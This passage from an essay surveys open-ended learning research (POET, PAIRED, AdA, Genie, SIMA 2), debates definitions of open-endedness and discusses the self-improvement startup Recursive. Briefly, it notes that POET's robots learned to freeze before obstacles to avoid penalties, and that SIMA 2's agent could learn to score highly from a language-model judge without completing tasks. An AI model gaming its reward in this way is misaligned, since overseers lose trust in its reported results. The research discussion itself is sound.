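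When the number of active courses passes a limit (20 in the main experiments), the algorithm retires the oldest one. The fourth step uses the idea behind quality-diversity, that a changed copy of one solution can become the best solution of a different kind.

One run shows why this step matters. The robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, which works when there is nothing to trip over. POET copied the course, added small stumps, and put a copy of the robot there. The copy kept stumbling, but after several hundred rounds of training it had learned to stand and jump over the stumps. POET then tried it on the flat course, where it beat the original robot and replaced it. After further training there, it scored 349 points. The researchers also trained the original robot for another 3,000 rounds without any transfer, but it stayed on its knees and scored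 only 309.

### Training directly on the hardest terrain

Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new robots on them from scratch with the same training method. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 points on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 among high stumps, all far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The robots learned to walk up to the first dangerous obstacle and stand still until time ran out, because that avoids the penalty for falling. This is the same kind of trap as the corridor that ends just short of the exit.

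To test whether starting with easier courses would be enough, the researchers built a curriculum for each target. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target whenever the robot was ready. Each attempt got as much training as POET had spent on the same course and all its ancestors. The curriculum often succeeded on the easiest class of target but failed on the harder ones, where at least two of the three kinds of obstacle were well beyond those in a standard benchmark course.

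This comparison has a hindsight problem, as the Picbreeder skull did. The researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had solved, so POET could not lose. The comparison left out courses that direct training would have solved but POET would never have produced. Wang and colleagues concede that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target chosen in advance.

A second experiment is less open to this objection because it compares POET with a version that has transfer switched off. In three runs, that version solved no course in the hardest class. The researchers also drew 3,000 courses at random from the three difficulty classes and measured how close each version had come to them. Normal POET covered this space significantly better. Across its three runs, about half of the nearly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident succeeded. These results are good evidence that swapping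 solutions between problems helps, at least for robots crossing obstacle courses.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Enhanced POET*, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as well as evolution strategies. They chose fifteen courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, picking those that had looked hardest at first. They also tried a smoother curriculum that raised the landscape from flat to full height in steps of 2 percent. With the same amount of computing as POET, both approaches solved some of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

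### When the obstacle courses ran out

The 2020 paper also shows when the original POET's progress stalled. Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that the system eventually solved and that were neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the robots so far. In the original version, this count levelled off after about 20,000 of 60,000 rounds. Its courses could contain only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes, and the program gradually used up the useful combinations.

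They replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that gives the height of the ground at each point, much as Picbreeder's networks gave the brightness of each point in a picture. Because such a network can grow, it can describe ever more intricate landscapes. But without the list of stump heights, they no longer had a descriptor to measure how different two courses were.

Their solution was to compare courses by how the robots rank on them. Suppose there are three robots, A, B and C. The best on a course scores 0.5, the second 0 and the worst −0.5. On flat ground A is the best and C the worst, because C walks with one leg raised and wastes energy, so the flat course has the description (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course full of stumps the raised leg is an advantage and the order reverses, which gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two descriptions is about 1.4, so the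 stumps count as a new kind of challenge. A slightly bumpier course that leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0 from the flat one, so it does not count as new.

This partly answers the complaint that a person's choice of descriptor decides what a search can find. The measure isn't defined in terms of gaps or stumps, though a person still wrote the reward and the physics. On the old obstacle courses, the system needed about 82 percent more computation than with the hand-made descriptor to reach the same variety.

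With these changes, the number of new courses solved rose almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after round 30,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to learn. They still expect the count to level off eventually, because a two-legged robot can physically cross only so many landscapes. They call the algorithm "arguably unbounded", but testing that claim would require a world that doesn't run out of new challenges.

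### Choosing levels by regret

POET uses hand-picked scores of 50 and 300 to decide which courses are too hard or too easy. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object that it also has to generate and test many courses that it then discards.

In unsupervised environment design, a developer leaves some details of an environment blank, such as the positions of the walls in a grid. A program called the designer then fills them in to suit the agent's current abilities. The simplest designer places the walls at random, but random walls rarely form corridors. Another simple designer is rewarded when the agent fails, and it soon learns to wall off the goal completely.

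Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, a rival that plays the same levels as the learner. The regret of a level is the rival's score minus the learner's score. The designer and the rival both earn the regret as their reward, while the learner loses by it. Here are three made-up levels:

| Level | Rival's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
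| The room is empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A winding corridor leads to the goal | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A designer rewarded only for making the learner fail picks the level with the walled-off goal, where the learner scores lowest but has nothing to learn. PAIRED's designer picks the corridor because the rival's score shows that a better result is possible there. If the learner then matches the rival's score of 0.8 on that level, the regret falls to 0 and the designer has to find a new level.

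The method also discourages the designer from making levels far beyond the learner's ability. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for speed, and the learner scores 0 on both a short level and a longer one. The rival finishes the short level quickly and scores 0.9, but takes more time on the longer one and scores 0.6. The short level has the higher regret, so the designer prefers the easiest level that the learner can't yet solve.

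These designers follow rules that economists and philosophers study in the theory of decisions made without probabilities. Treating all levels as equally likely follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Preparing for the worst outcome is Wald's maximin rule, and minimising the largest regret is Savage's rule. Dennis and colleagues prove that Savage's rule picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. The other two rules don't guarantee this.

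The researchers tested PAIRED on agents that could see only a small part of a grid. After training, the agents faced levels drawn by people, with no further practice. In a level called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained by a designer rewarded only for making them fail, and 0 percent for agents trained on random levels. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups in none. Each figure comes from 50 trials, and PAIRED's agents still failed more often than not. But the levels PAIRED's designer built prepared agents for mazes far better than the other two methods did, even though the designer was never told what a maze was.

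The regret is less informative when the rival is less skilled. If a level is solvable but too hard for both agents, both score 0, and the regret is the same as for an impossible level. The proof that the learner ends up minimising its worst regret also assumes that the players reach a stable state in which none can gain by changing its own strategy, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that agents learning together don't always get there.

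*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mikayel Samvelyan's thesis, extends the idea to two-player games. Its system, MAESTRO, keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, stores the levels on which the learner had high regret against that opponent. It considers opponents and levels together because the opponent and the level that each have the highest average regret may not form the most instructive pair. For example, a racing track may be easy against a cautious driver and very hard against an aggressive one. Samvelyan tested the agents on human-designed laser-tag levels and copies of Formula 1 tracks, neither of which they had trained on.

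Regret and POET's filters both estimate how much an agent could still learn from a level. Neither measures whether the skill is worth having. Later systems such as OMNI-EPIC use a language model to judge this.

### Billions of tasks and a plateau

DeepMind tried the approach on a much larger scale with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that agents trained there without human demonstrations failed completely on only a small share of new test tasks, which were also impossible for people.

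The next version added rules that the agent has to discover. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent must find out by trial and error which objects to combine, and a wrong combination may use up an object it needs.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, the agent that DeepMind trained in this world. In tests, AdA plays the same task several times in a row and remembers earlier tries, but its weights stay fixed, so it has to work out the rules from what it has just seen. It did better with more tries on more than 80 percent of a thousand test tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

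The experiments then varied one ingredient at a time:

- Choosing tasks at random from the pool worked much worse than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The best method kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret.
- Larger networks did better, particularly on the tasks that the agent found hardest, though the gain did not always justify the extra computing.
- A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from it.
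- When the tasks were too simple, making the network bigger helped less.

Hughes and colleagues treat AdA as one of their leading examples of an open-ended system, but only over a horizon of about a month of training, after which they say its new abilities start to level off. They attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. AdA's experiments fit that explanation, since larger networks and richer tasks each helped, and each helped more when combined with the other.

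The phrase "25B possible task variants" understates the size of the world. The 25 billion tasks were a training sample from a space of more than 10⁴⁰. AdA can't have used up even that sample, because the version tested alone trained for 100 billion steps and each try lasts at least 75 steps, which allows at most about 1.3 billion tries. If the tasks limited AdA, it was because most of them resembled ones it had already met.

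One handwritten task, for example, requires the player to use one object as a tool for moving another, which almost never comes up in XLand. Human players solved it, but AdA did not. Billions more tasks of the usual kind would have given AdA hardly any practice with tools.

### Worlds learned from video

POET's courses and XLand's games can only contain what their programmers allowed for. Clune wanted a "Darwin Complete" way of describing environments, meaning one that could express any possible environment, and he proposed using neural networks to generate them. DeepMind's *Genie* (2024) takes a similar approach. It is a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, and it learned from unlabelled internet videos. It has 11 billion parameters and can turn a text description, photograph or sketch into a scene that a person can move around in.

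Learning from video is difficult because the video doesn't show which buttons anybody pressed. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Genie compresses each frame into a short code and learns a second code for the action that leads from one frame to the next. A predictor learns to produce the next frame's code from the current frame's code and the action code. A player then chooses the action codes, and the predictor generates the world one frame at a time. Nobody labels the action codes, but each has a consistent effect, so a player soon finds out which one moves the character to the right.

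Its successor, Genie 3, generates such worlds in real time, and people can explore them with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind has placed an agent called SIMA 2 in them. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Gemini language model that the team retrained, mostly on recordings of people playing, to play 3D games from the picture on the screen. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

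The best measurements of SIMA 2 come from the games it trained on. In those games it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, although it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. Some tasks allowed only a few seconds, and human players often ran out of time, so the team recorded how they did without a time limit as well. It also tested SIMA 2 in two games kept out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking game released in 2024. Minecraft is a weaker test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game because Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about it.

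The team only described what SIMA 2 did in the Genie 3 worlds and gives no success rate. One reason may be that a generated street has no score counter or stored list of objects for a program to check. The tests show that an agent can follow instructions in places that no programmer built. They don't yet show how reliably it does so, or how much it would improve elsewhere after training there. An agent trained in a generated world might also pick up the world model's mistakes, such as a wall that disappears when the agent looks away.

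*SIMA 2* also reports that its agent can learn new skills in an unfamiliar environment without human help, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring the attempts. This is close to what Clune had in mind, and the paper cites him. But the scorer is a language model working from a recording, so an agent could learn to get high scores without completing the task.

### Where an experience-first agent gets its problems

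POET, PAIRED and AdA all use reinforcement learning with a changing supply of tasks. Their agents act, a program measures what happened, and the agents' weights change. The rewards are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense because they depend on how far a robot walked or whether it reached the goal, rather than on a person judging the action beforehand. None of the three learned from recordings of people. In these respects, they are already experience-first systems.

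An agent that learns mainly from its own actions in a simulation depends on the simulation's designer for variety, so it needs something like endlessly generated environments. This applies to Ineffable Intelligence to the extent that it trains its agents in simulated worlds. An agent in the real world doesn't depend on a designer in the same way, since the world is already varied enough. But the real world can't be sped up, and an agent there can't restart after a serious mistake.

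The source of the variety is a harder problem for a strict version of the experience-first case. People wrote the rules of POET's courses and XLand's games, and progress slowed once the agents had learned most of what those rules could offer. Genie's worlds avoid many of these limits because the model learned from an enormous amount of video, much of which people filmed or made. SIMA 2 depends on human data even more, through its language model and its recorded games. None of these systems yet combines a world free of human data with a supply of problems that shows no sign of running out.

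## The case that superintelligence needs open-endedness built on foundation models

Endlessly generated environments have so far depended on people for their variety. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and count human data as an advantage.

Their argument starts by defining superintelligence as an AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People keep adding to their knowledge and technology, so an AI that outdoes people must also be able to keep making discoveries. They argue that a model trained once on a fixed body of text and images can't do that, however large the body is.

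Open-ended search could supply the discoveries, but on its own it has always struggled to find what people care about. A search of all of mathematics might produce mostly obscure theorems, so the foundation model has to steer it. Hughes and colleagues think only a few steps may remain before foundation models become open-ended. Much of this depends on what "open-ended" means, so they begin with a definition.

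### The two conditions

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be papers, programs, pictures or trained agents. An observer looks at the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, number T. The loss, ℓ(t,T), measures how wrong the prediction is on average, and the system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- It is novel if there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. For any t and any later T, some artifact T′ after T has a higher loss, so ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).
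- It is learnable if seeing more always helps. For any artifact T, an observer who has seen t′ artifacts predicts it better than one who has seen fewer, so ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T) whenever t < t′ < T.

The table works through three simple formulas for the loss.

| Loss | Seen 10, predicting number 20 | Seen 10, predicting number 30 | Seen 15, predicting number 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 10 | 20 | 5 | Novel and learnable |
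| 1 + 1/t | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 | Learnable but not novel |
| T | 20 | 30 | 20 | Novel but not learnable |

Suppose an observer watches a television that shows only random noise and predicts the brightness of one dot, which varies around a fixed average with a variance of 1. Her best guess is the average of the values she has seen. After t frames, the expected squared error of that guess is 1 + 1/t, which is 1.10 after 10 frames and 1.07 after 15. The error approaches 1 but never falls below it, because each frame is random. The television is not novel, because frame 30 is no harder to predict than frame 20 from the same past frames.

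A loss of T would come from noise that increases with every frame, where earlier frames don't help predict later ones. Hughes and colleagues instead use the example of a television that someone keeps switching to a random new channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help her predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues have no separate term for interest in their formulas. They build it into the loss, which counts only the features that the observer wants to predict. A research student reading another lab's papers will probably ignore the font and pay close attention to a new method, so her loss depends on how well she predicts the method. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before she knows anything about the system. Otherwise she could ignore the papers, make up her own line of research, and call the lab open-ended because her own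 ideas were new and learnable.

### The choice of observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but couldn't learn from any of them. An alien who knows far more than people about flight would understand every design and never be surprised. The machine would be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs new and could learn from them.

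Go works the same way. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in AlphaZero's play. An average player would be surprised early in its training, but its style would eventually become too unusual for them to learn from. Strong players are skilled enough to follow its play, though they still lose to it.

Memory also affects whether a series stays learnable. Suppose a woman reads a saved copy of Wikipedia, from the easiest articles to the hardest. She keeps meeting new ideas, and the earlier articles help her understand the later ones. But eventually she starts to forget what she has read. Once she no longer remembers what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder, and the series stops being learnable for her. If she instead reads only about elliptic curve cryptography, she will understand every article but run out of new ones.

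Hughes and colleagues therefore assess open-endedness over a specified time horizon. A system can be open-ended for a month, as they judge AdA to have been, and later stop being so. They give priority to human observers because the aim is to make things people value. They say open-endedness can be measured for a fixed observer by asking people to judge or predict the artifacts, using a language model as the judge, or training a program to predict them.

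### A running total of coin tosses

The definition also covers systems that few people would call open-ended. The following calculation uses only the two conditions above, but it isn't in the paper.

A random walk is the running total of repeated fair coin tosses, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1. After t tosses, the best prediction of the total after T tosses is the current total, because the coming tosses are as likely to raise it as to lower it. The prediction error is the sum of the remaining T − t steps. Each step squared is 1, and the steps are independent with mean zero, so the products of different steps average to zero. The expected squared error is therefore T − t.

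For example, suppose someone has seen 10 tosses and predicts the total after 12. In a quarter of cases the total goes up by 2, in a quarter it goes down by 2, and in half it ends where it was. The average squared error is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4, which is 2.

The loss T − t met both conditions in the table, so the coin's running total is open-ended for as long as anyone keeps tossing. An observer who watches longer learns only the current total.

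The total wanders to values it hasn't reached before, but a process can meet the conditions without doing so. Suppose each day's temperature differs from the seasonal normal by half of yesterday's difference plus a random shock with a variance of 1. If the loss is the expected squared error, it is 1 for a forecast one day ahead, 1.25 for two days and about 1.31 for three, and it approaches a limit of about 1.33. The loss always rises a little as the forecast reaches further ahead and always falls a little with newer information. The conditions require the loss to rise but set no minimum increase, so the weather meets them even though it keeps returning to the same average.

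The paper's appendix on the subtleties of the definition doesn't discuss random walks, but it does suggest a variant of learnability in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more. Applied to the errors in a single run, this could exclude the coin, since one more toss makes the observer's prediction worse in up to half of cases. But Hughes and colleagues offer it as a looser, more practical condition, and a threshold strict enough to exclude the coin might also exclude a student who learns from most papers but is misled by some. Another version in the paper measures how many bits it takes to describe an artifact, given the earlier ones. The coin passes that too, because it takes more bits to say where the total will be after a hundred tosses than after two.

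Subtracting an estimate of the part of the loss that comes from pure chance would work better, as Hughes and colleagues propose elsewhere in the paper. All of the coin's loss is chance, so nothing would be left and the coin would fail the test. They suggest this only as a practical aid because they think averaging removes chance in principle, but it doesn't. The noisy television fails the test because its chance error is the same for every frame, whereas the coin's chance error grows. Subtracting chance would repair the definition, but somebody would then have to say how much of a future surprise is luck and how much the observer could have learned to expect, and this would be hard to do for the next decade of physics.

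Hughes and colleagues could also reply that no human observer would choose a loss that depends on the exact total of some coin tosses. This is fair, but it means that the choice of loss excludes the trivial cases. In novelty search, the behaviour descriptor excludes them, and a person has to choose that too.

### Other definitions

Other researchers already use the 2024 definition. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, applies the definition's two conditions to that method in an appendix.

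*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly earlier, less demanding definition, under which a process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that observer considers new. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on would qualify if the observer were naive enough. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because an observer who has learned to count can predict every later goal perfectly.

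Sigaud and colleagues suggest two remedies for this problem. One is a more demanding observer, who accepts only things that are "interestingly new". The other is to require new kinds of goals as well as new goals of the same kind, so the agent would have to move on from counting. They warn that the new kinds could be trivial too. They also note that nobody can check the definition in practice, because it would mean waiting forever.

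Their definition separates open-ended learning from continual learning, in which the best agents never stop changing. For example, an agent whose surroundings cycle through a few familiar states might have to keep relearning what it has forgotten, even though nothing new ever happens. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) calls a process open-ended if the set of things an individual considers possible keeps growing. It also distinguishes theories that add something new from those whose statements already followed from the old theory.

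Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that novelty and learnability don't capture whether an agent improves, because an agent could keep producing new and learnable policies without learning anything that improves its results. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward as the least information an agent needs about its environment to earn that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.

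They work this out for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as which slot machine to play, and receives a reward whose average size it doesn't know. With eight machines, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the best one, so no agent needs more than three bits of useful information. Even an infinite row of unrelated machines isn't open-ended, because the useful information grows at most with the logarithm of the number of plays.

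Their open-ended example is an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six helps. The agent may turn on any finite number of them. An agent that only ever considers the first ten switches can use at most ten bits, so it eventually stops improving. An agent that applies a standard method to the whole row also fails, because there are always more untested switches that might be good, and most of those it turns on do harm. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and widening the range as it learns, much as POET gradually made its courses harder.

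This definition handles the coin better, since knowing the total doesn't earn a reward. But it applies only to bandits, where an action has no effect on the situation the agent faces next. Zhu and Van Roy also acknowledge that the designer has to plan how the range widens. The definition requires a reward, which novelty search was designed to do without, and in this respect it is closer to Silver and Sutton's view than to Lehman and Stanley's.

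### Verdicts on four systems

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to four cases, assuming a human observer. They argue from published results and don't calculate the loss for any of the cases.

| System | Artifacts | Verdict | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Its successive policies during training | Open-ended but narrow | The rules of Go |
| AdA | Its successive versions during training | Open-ended for about a month | The richness of the tasks and the size of the network |
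| POET | Pairs of obstacle courses and robots | Open-ended until the robots master every possible course | The way the program describes a course |
| Current foundation models | What a model produces after training on a fixed dataset | Not open-ended | The dataset |

From a strong player's perspective, AlphaGo fits the definition well, but only for a while, because Go is a finite game and training can't go beyond perfect play. Hughes and colleagues also note that people can learn from AlphaGo's moves largely because people invented the game. A system can be open-ended without exploring everything. For example, reimplementations of AlphaZero lost to strategies that their training had missed and that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

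The reasoning about POET is weaker. Hughes and colleagues say that it is novel because random changes produce new courses, and learnable because each change is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. The coin's running total has the same two features. A program that kept changing courses at random, with no robots in them, would count as open-ended on the same grounds until it ran out of possible courses. POET is impressive because its robots learn to cross the courses, and this part of the reasoning doesn't use that fact.

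Foundation models fail to be open-ended for the same reason as the noisy television. A trained model has learned one distribution, a fixed set of probabilities for what it might write, so if an observer keeps drawing separate answers from it, the thousandth is no harder to predict than the tenth. Hughes and colleagues add that a model may still look open-ended to people who can't remember everything it covers, and that its limits show in narrower areas such as planning. The planning studies they cite tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

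However, the comparison with AlphaGo is uneven, because Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo by the series of policies that appeared during training but judge foundation models by what a single finished model does. AlphaGo with fixed weights would also have failed their test for open-endedness. A company's successive language models, each trained on newer data, might well pass if judged as a series.

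Hughes and colleagues anticipate the objection that the data isn't really fixed, because developers retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own conversations. Some researchers fear that models trained on other models' output will get worse. Hughes and colleagues think instead that retraining could lead to superintelligence if open-ended search selected the data.

Retraining makes the series of models open-ended, but people help produce that series by collecting the data, choosing the methods and using the models. Human science and technology were open-ended before language models existed, so the series doesn't show that models can be open-ended without people. A model that is trained once and left alone is still not open-ended.

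Long contexts further weaken the verdict of Hughes and colleagues. A model's answer depends on its context, the text it works from. If someone puts the model's earlier results into its next prompt, its answers are no longer separate draws from one distribution. Hughes and colleagues accept that this "breaks the logic" of their verdict. They write that a model could use its context to keep recombining ideas, provided that something outside the model checks the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) likewise places language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

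A context can hold only so much text, though, so a system that builds on its discoveries for years needs external storage, such as an archive. Voyager stores what it learns in a skill library and tests its ideas in the game. So fixed training data rules out open-endedness only for a frozen model with no lasting memory and no way to test its ideas. This is a much narrower claim than saying that models trained on human data can't make discoveries.

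### Does "essential" follow?

The paper's title says that open-endedness is essential for superintelligence, but this doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence alone. A machine that diagnosed illnesses, designed bridges and proved theorems better than any specialist would be superintelligent when it was finished, even if it never learned anything again, because no human could match it on a wide range of tasks. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about AI-generating algorithms of the kind Clune proposed. Such an algorithm, if its goal were to pass a Turing test, could stop producing anything new once it had passed.

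One way to close the gap is to include invention among the tasks. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a 1965 definition by the mathematician I. J. Good that does this. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines than people can. Such a machine must be able to discover things. But every inventor makes a finite number of inventions, so a machine could surpass them all with a larger but still finite number.

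A better argument is that a machine can become superhuman without being open-ended but can't stay superhuman. People as a group keep inventing things and creating new tasks. A machine that never learned anything after it was finished would eventually face tasks it had never seen, and people might overtake it at some of them. Sigaud and colleagues quote an early version of this argument from 1969, by a writer named Reader. He held that the human intellect can master an infinite range of tasks because it can learn, so a machine could go on passing for human only if it were open-ended too.

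This is the most convincing form of the claim, but it has two weak points. Nobody knows whether the range of tasks people can master is infinite, and a finished machine might be general enough to handle new tasks from instructions alone. Sigaud and colleagues accept that an agent could eventually learn enough to meet any later goal without further learning, if its environment doesn't change and its supply of new goals isn't endless. We don't know whether the world is like that.

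Whether a superintelligence is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that if its results became too hard for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for human observers. It would be just as superintelligent. They reply that it might still be open-ended to itself, because an artificial observer could remember more than people can. But that makes their claim less interesting, since they treat human observers as the most important. It seems better to treat people's ability to learn from a superintelligence as something they should want rather than as part of the definition of superintelligence.

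*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a preprint, argues that no machine can be open-ended for ever on its own, because every physical system is finite and its novelty must eventually run out unless more comes from outside. It also argues, in agreement with Hughes and colleagues, that a system can keep getting better at prediction within a fixed set of concepts without ever becoming able to form new ones. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions of its formal model. If they are right, "open-ended" has to describe a machine together with its surroundings, or a machine over a limited time.

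### Four routes

The body of the paper makes a more modest claim than its title. Hughes and colleagues concede that any superintelligence would have learned from a finite amount of data, so a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. They call open-endedness experiential because what counts as new and learnable depends on what the system has already produced and what the observer now believes. The system therefore has to adapt as it goes. People also rarely record how ideas develop. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts.

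They take the scientific method as their model and sketch four overlapping ways to build it into AI, though they don't intend the list to be complete.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine what it learns from, and its exploration is hard to guide when there are far too many things to try. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a "proxy observer", a component that estimates what human observers would find new and learnable. Earlier systems used simple measures for this, such as the size of the agent's prediction errors. A language model can predict from a task's description whether a person would find it interesting. Agents can also learn alongside each other, so that each one's progress changes the problem for the rest.

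A model could also improve itself. It would form hypotheses beyond its training data, check them with search engines, calculators or simulations, find its own weaknesses and learn from the results. By 2024 researchers had language models that corrected their own code, criticised and revised their own answers, and scored their own answers for further training. Hughes and colleagues say only that these examples "hint at" the possibility of open-ended improvement. The model needs a reliable way to evaluate itself, and it can't find its weaknesses if its judgement has the same blind spots as its answers.

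In task generation, a program keeps adapting problems to the agent's ability, as POET and PAIRED do. Foundation models widen the choice of problems. An agent can work on the real internet, which keeps growing and is full of things people care about. Alternatively, a world model like Genie can generate scenes while another model evaluates whether the agent has succeeded.

The fourth route uses evolutionary algorithms in which a language model handles mutation and selection. These systems had already produced new mathematical results and written reward functions for simulated robots. Hughes and colleagues describe them as confined to specific domains and say that making code evolution work more generally was still an open problem.

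Most of the examples in this part of the paper are early results in narrow settings, so they make the four routes plausible without showing that any of them leads to superintelligence. The routes also depend, to different degrees, on how well a foundation model can judge what is worth pursuing. If its judgments are poor, or only reflect what people already like, combining it with open-ended search loses much of its advantage over ordinary search.

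### The company founded on the thesis

Rocktäschel, who according to NDTV led research on open-endedness and self-improvement at DeepMind, is now trying to put the position into practice. He started Recursive with Richard Socher, its chief executive and a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. The investor GV lists Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi as the other co-founders. The company was four months old and had about 20 people when the first reports of its funding appeared in spring 2026, according to Pratty in the technology news site Sifted.

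According to The Decoder, the company announced in May 2026 that the quickest way to superintelligence would be an AI that keeps improving itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. Rocktäschel's reasoning draws on the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who described an "information barrier", a point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to take in. Rocktäschel wants to get past it by automating the scientific method.

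GV summarises the core idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code". The system would run experiments on itself, identify its limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV has invested in the company, so its account is a statement of intent rather than an independent assessment. The slogan also leaves out the model's weights. A language model's code is fairly short, and most of what the model can do depends on weights learned from data. A system that rewrites its code would still have to get better data or learn more from the data it has.

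According to NDTV, Socher says that one AI improving another is only improvement, and that recursive self-improvement means automating the whole process of having ideas, carrying them out and checking them. Der Spiegel (2026) explains that an ordinary program solves the problem it receives and waits for the next one, whereas an open-ended algorithm looks for a harder problem by itself and learns from each.

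Hughes and colleagues claimed that superintelligence needs open-endedness, whereas Recursive claims that open-ended self-improvement is the quickest way to reach it. If a rival reached superintelligence first by another method, Recursive would be wrong, but Hughes and colleagues could still be right if the rival's system were open-ended.

The aim has also narrowed. The paper is about discoveries of any kind that people find new and can learn from, while the company is starting with improvements to AI. Those are easier to measure, but a benchmark score is the kind of fixed goal Stanley and Lehman distrusted, unless the system actually invents new tests as it goes. In July 2026, when Recursive announced a $410 million cloud-computing agreement with Amazon (2026), the first results it cited were records on three benchmarks.

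## The case for learning from experience first

Hughes and colleagues want to keep the foundation model because it has absorbed human judgement about what is worth finding. Silver and Sutton think relying on this judgement will eventually hold AI back. They grant that imitating people has produced systems with a remarkable range of abilities, but doubt that imitation alone can make a system better than people at mathematics, coding or science. Silver told *WIRED* that human data is like a fossil fuel that gave AI a shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

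### What human data can't supply

Silver and Sutton support their point with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that never tests its beliefs against the world will become an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

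This is a strong argument for experiments but a weaker one against learning from human data. The physicists who went beyond Newton had learned his mechanics first, and a language model can propose experiments for a laboratory to run.

Silver and Sutton argue that a learner will soon outgrow any static procedure for making synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program or another model. If a program writes multiplication exercises, a model that has mastered multiplication gains nothing from more of them. Javed, Sutton's partner at Oak Lab, adds in his interview with Sequoia Capital that someone has to know which synthetic data is good. His example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. To write training data for it, engineers would need an expert on flying by echoes, who may not exist, whereas the drone would produce the data itself by flying around and listening.

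The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed answered that engineers have to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulation and the road, and that an agent could do this itself. His answer also implies, though, that the method works if a company can pay for enough engineers. Silver and Sutton's argument is about static simulations, so it doesn't apply to PAIRED, whose designer changes its levels as the learner improves. Javed's argument still applies, because people wrote the rules of PAIRED's grid world.

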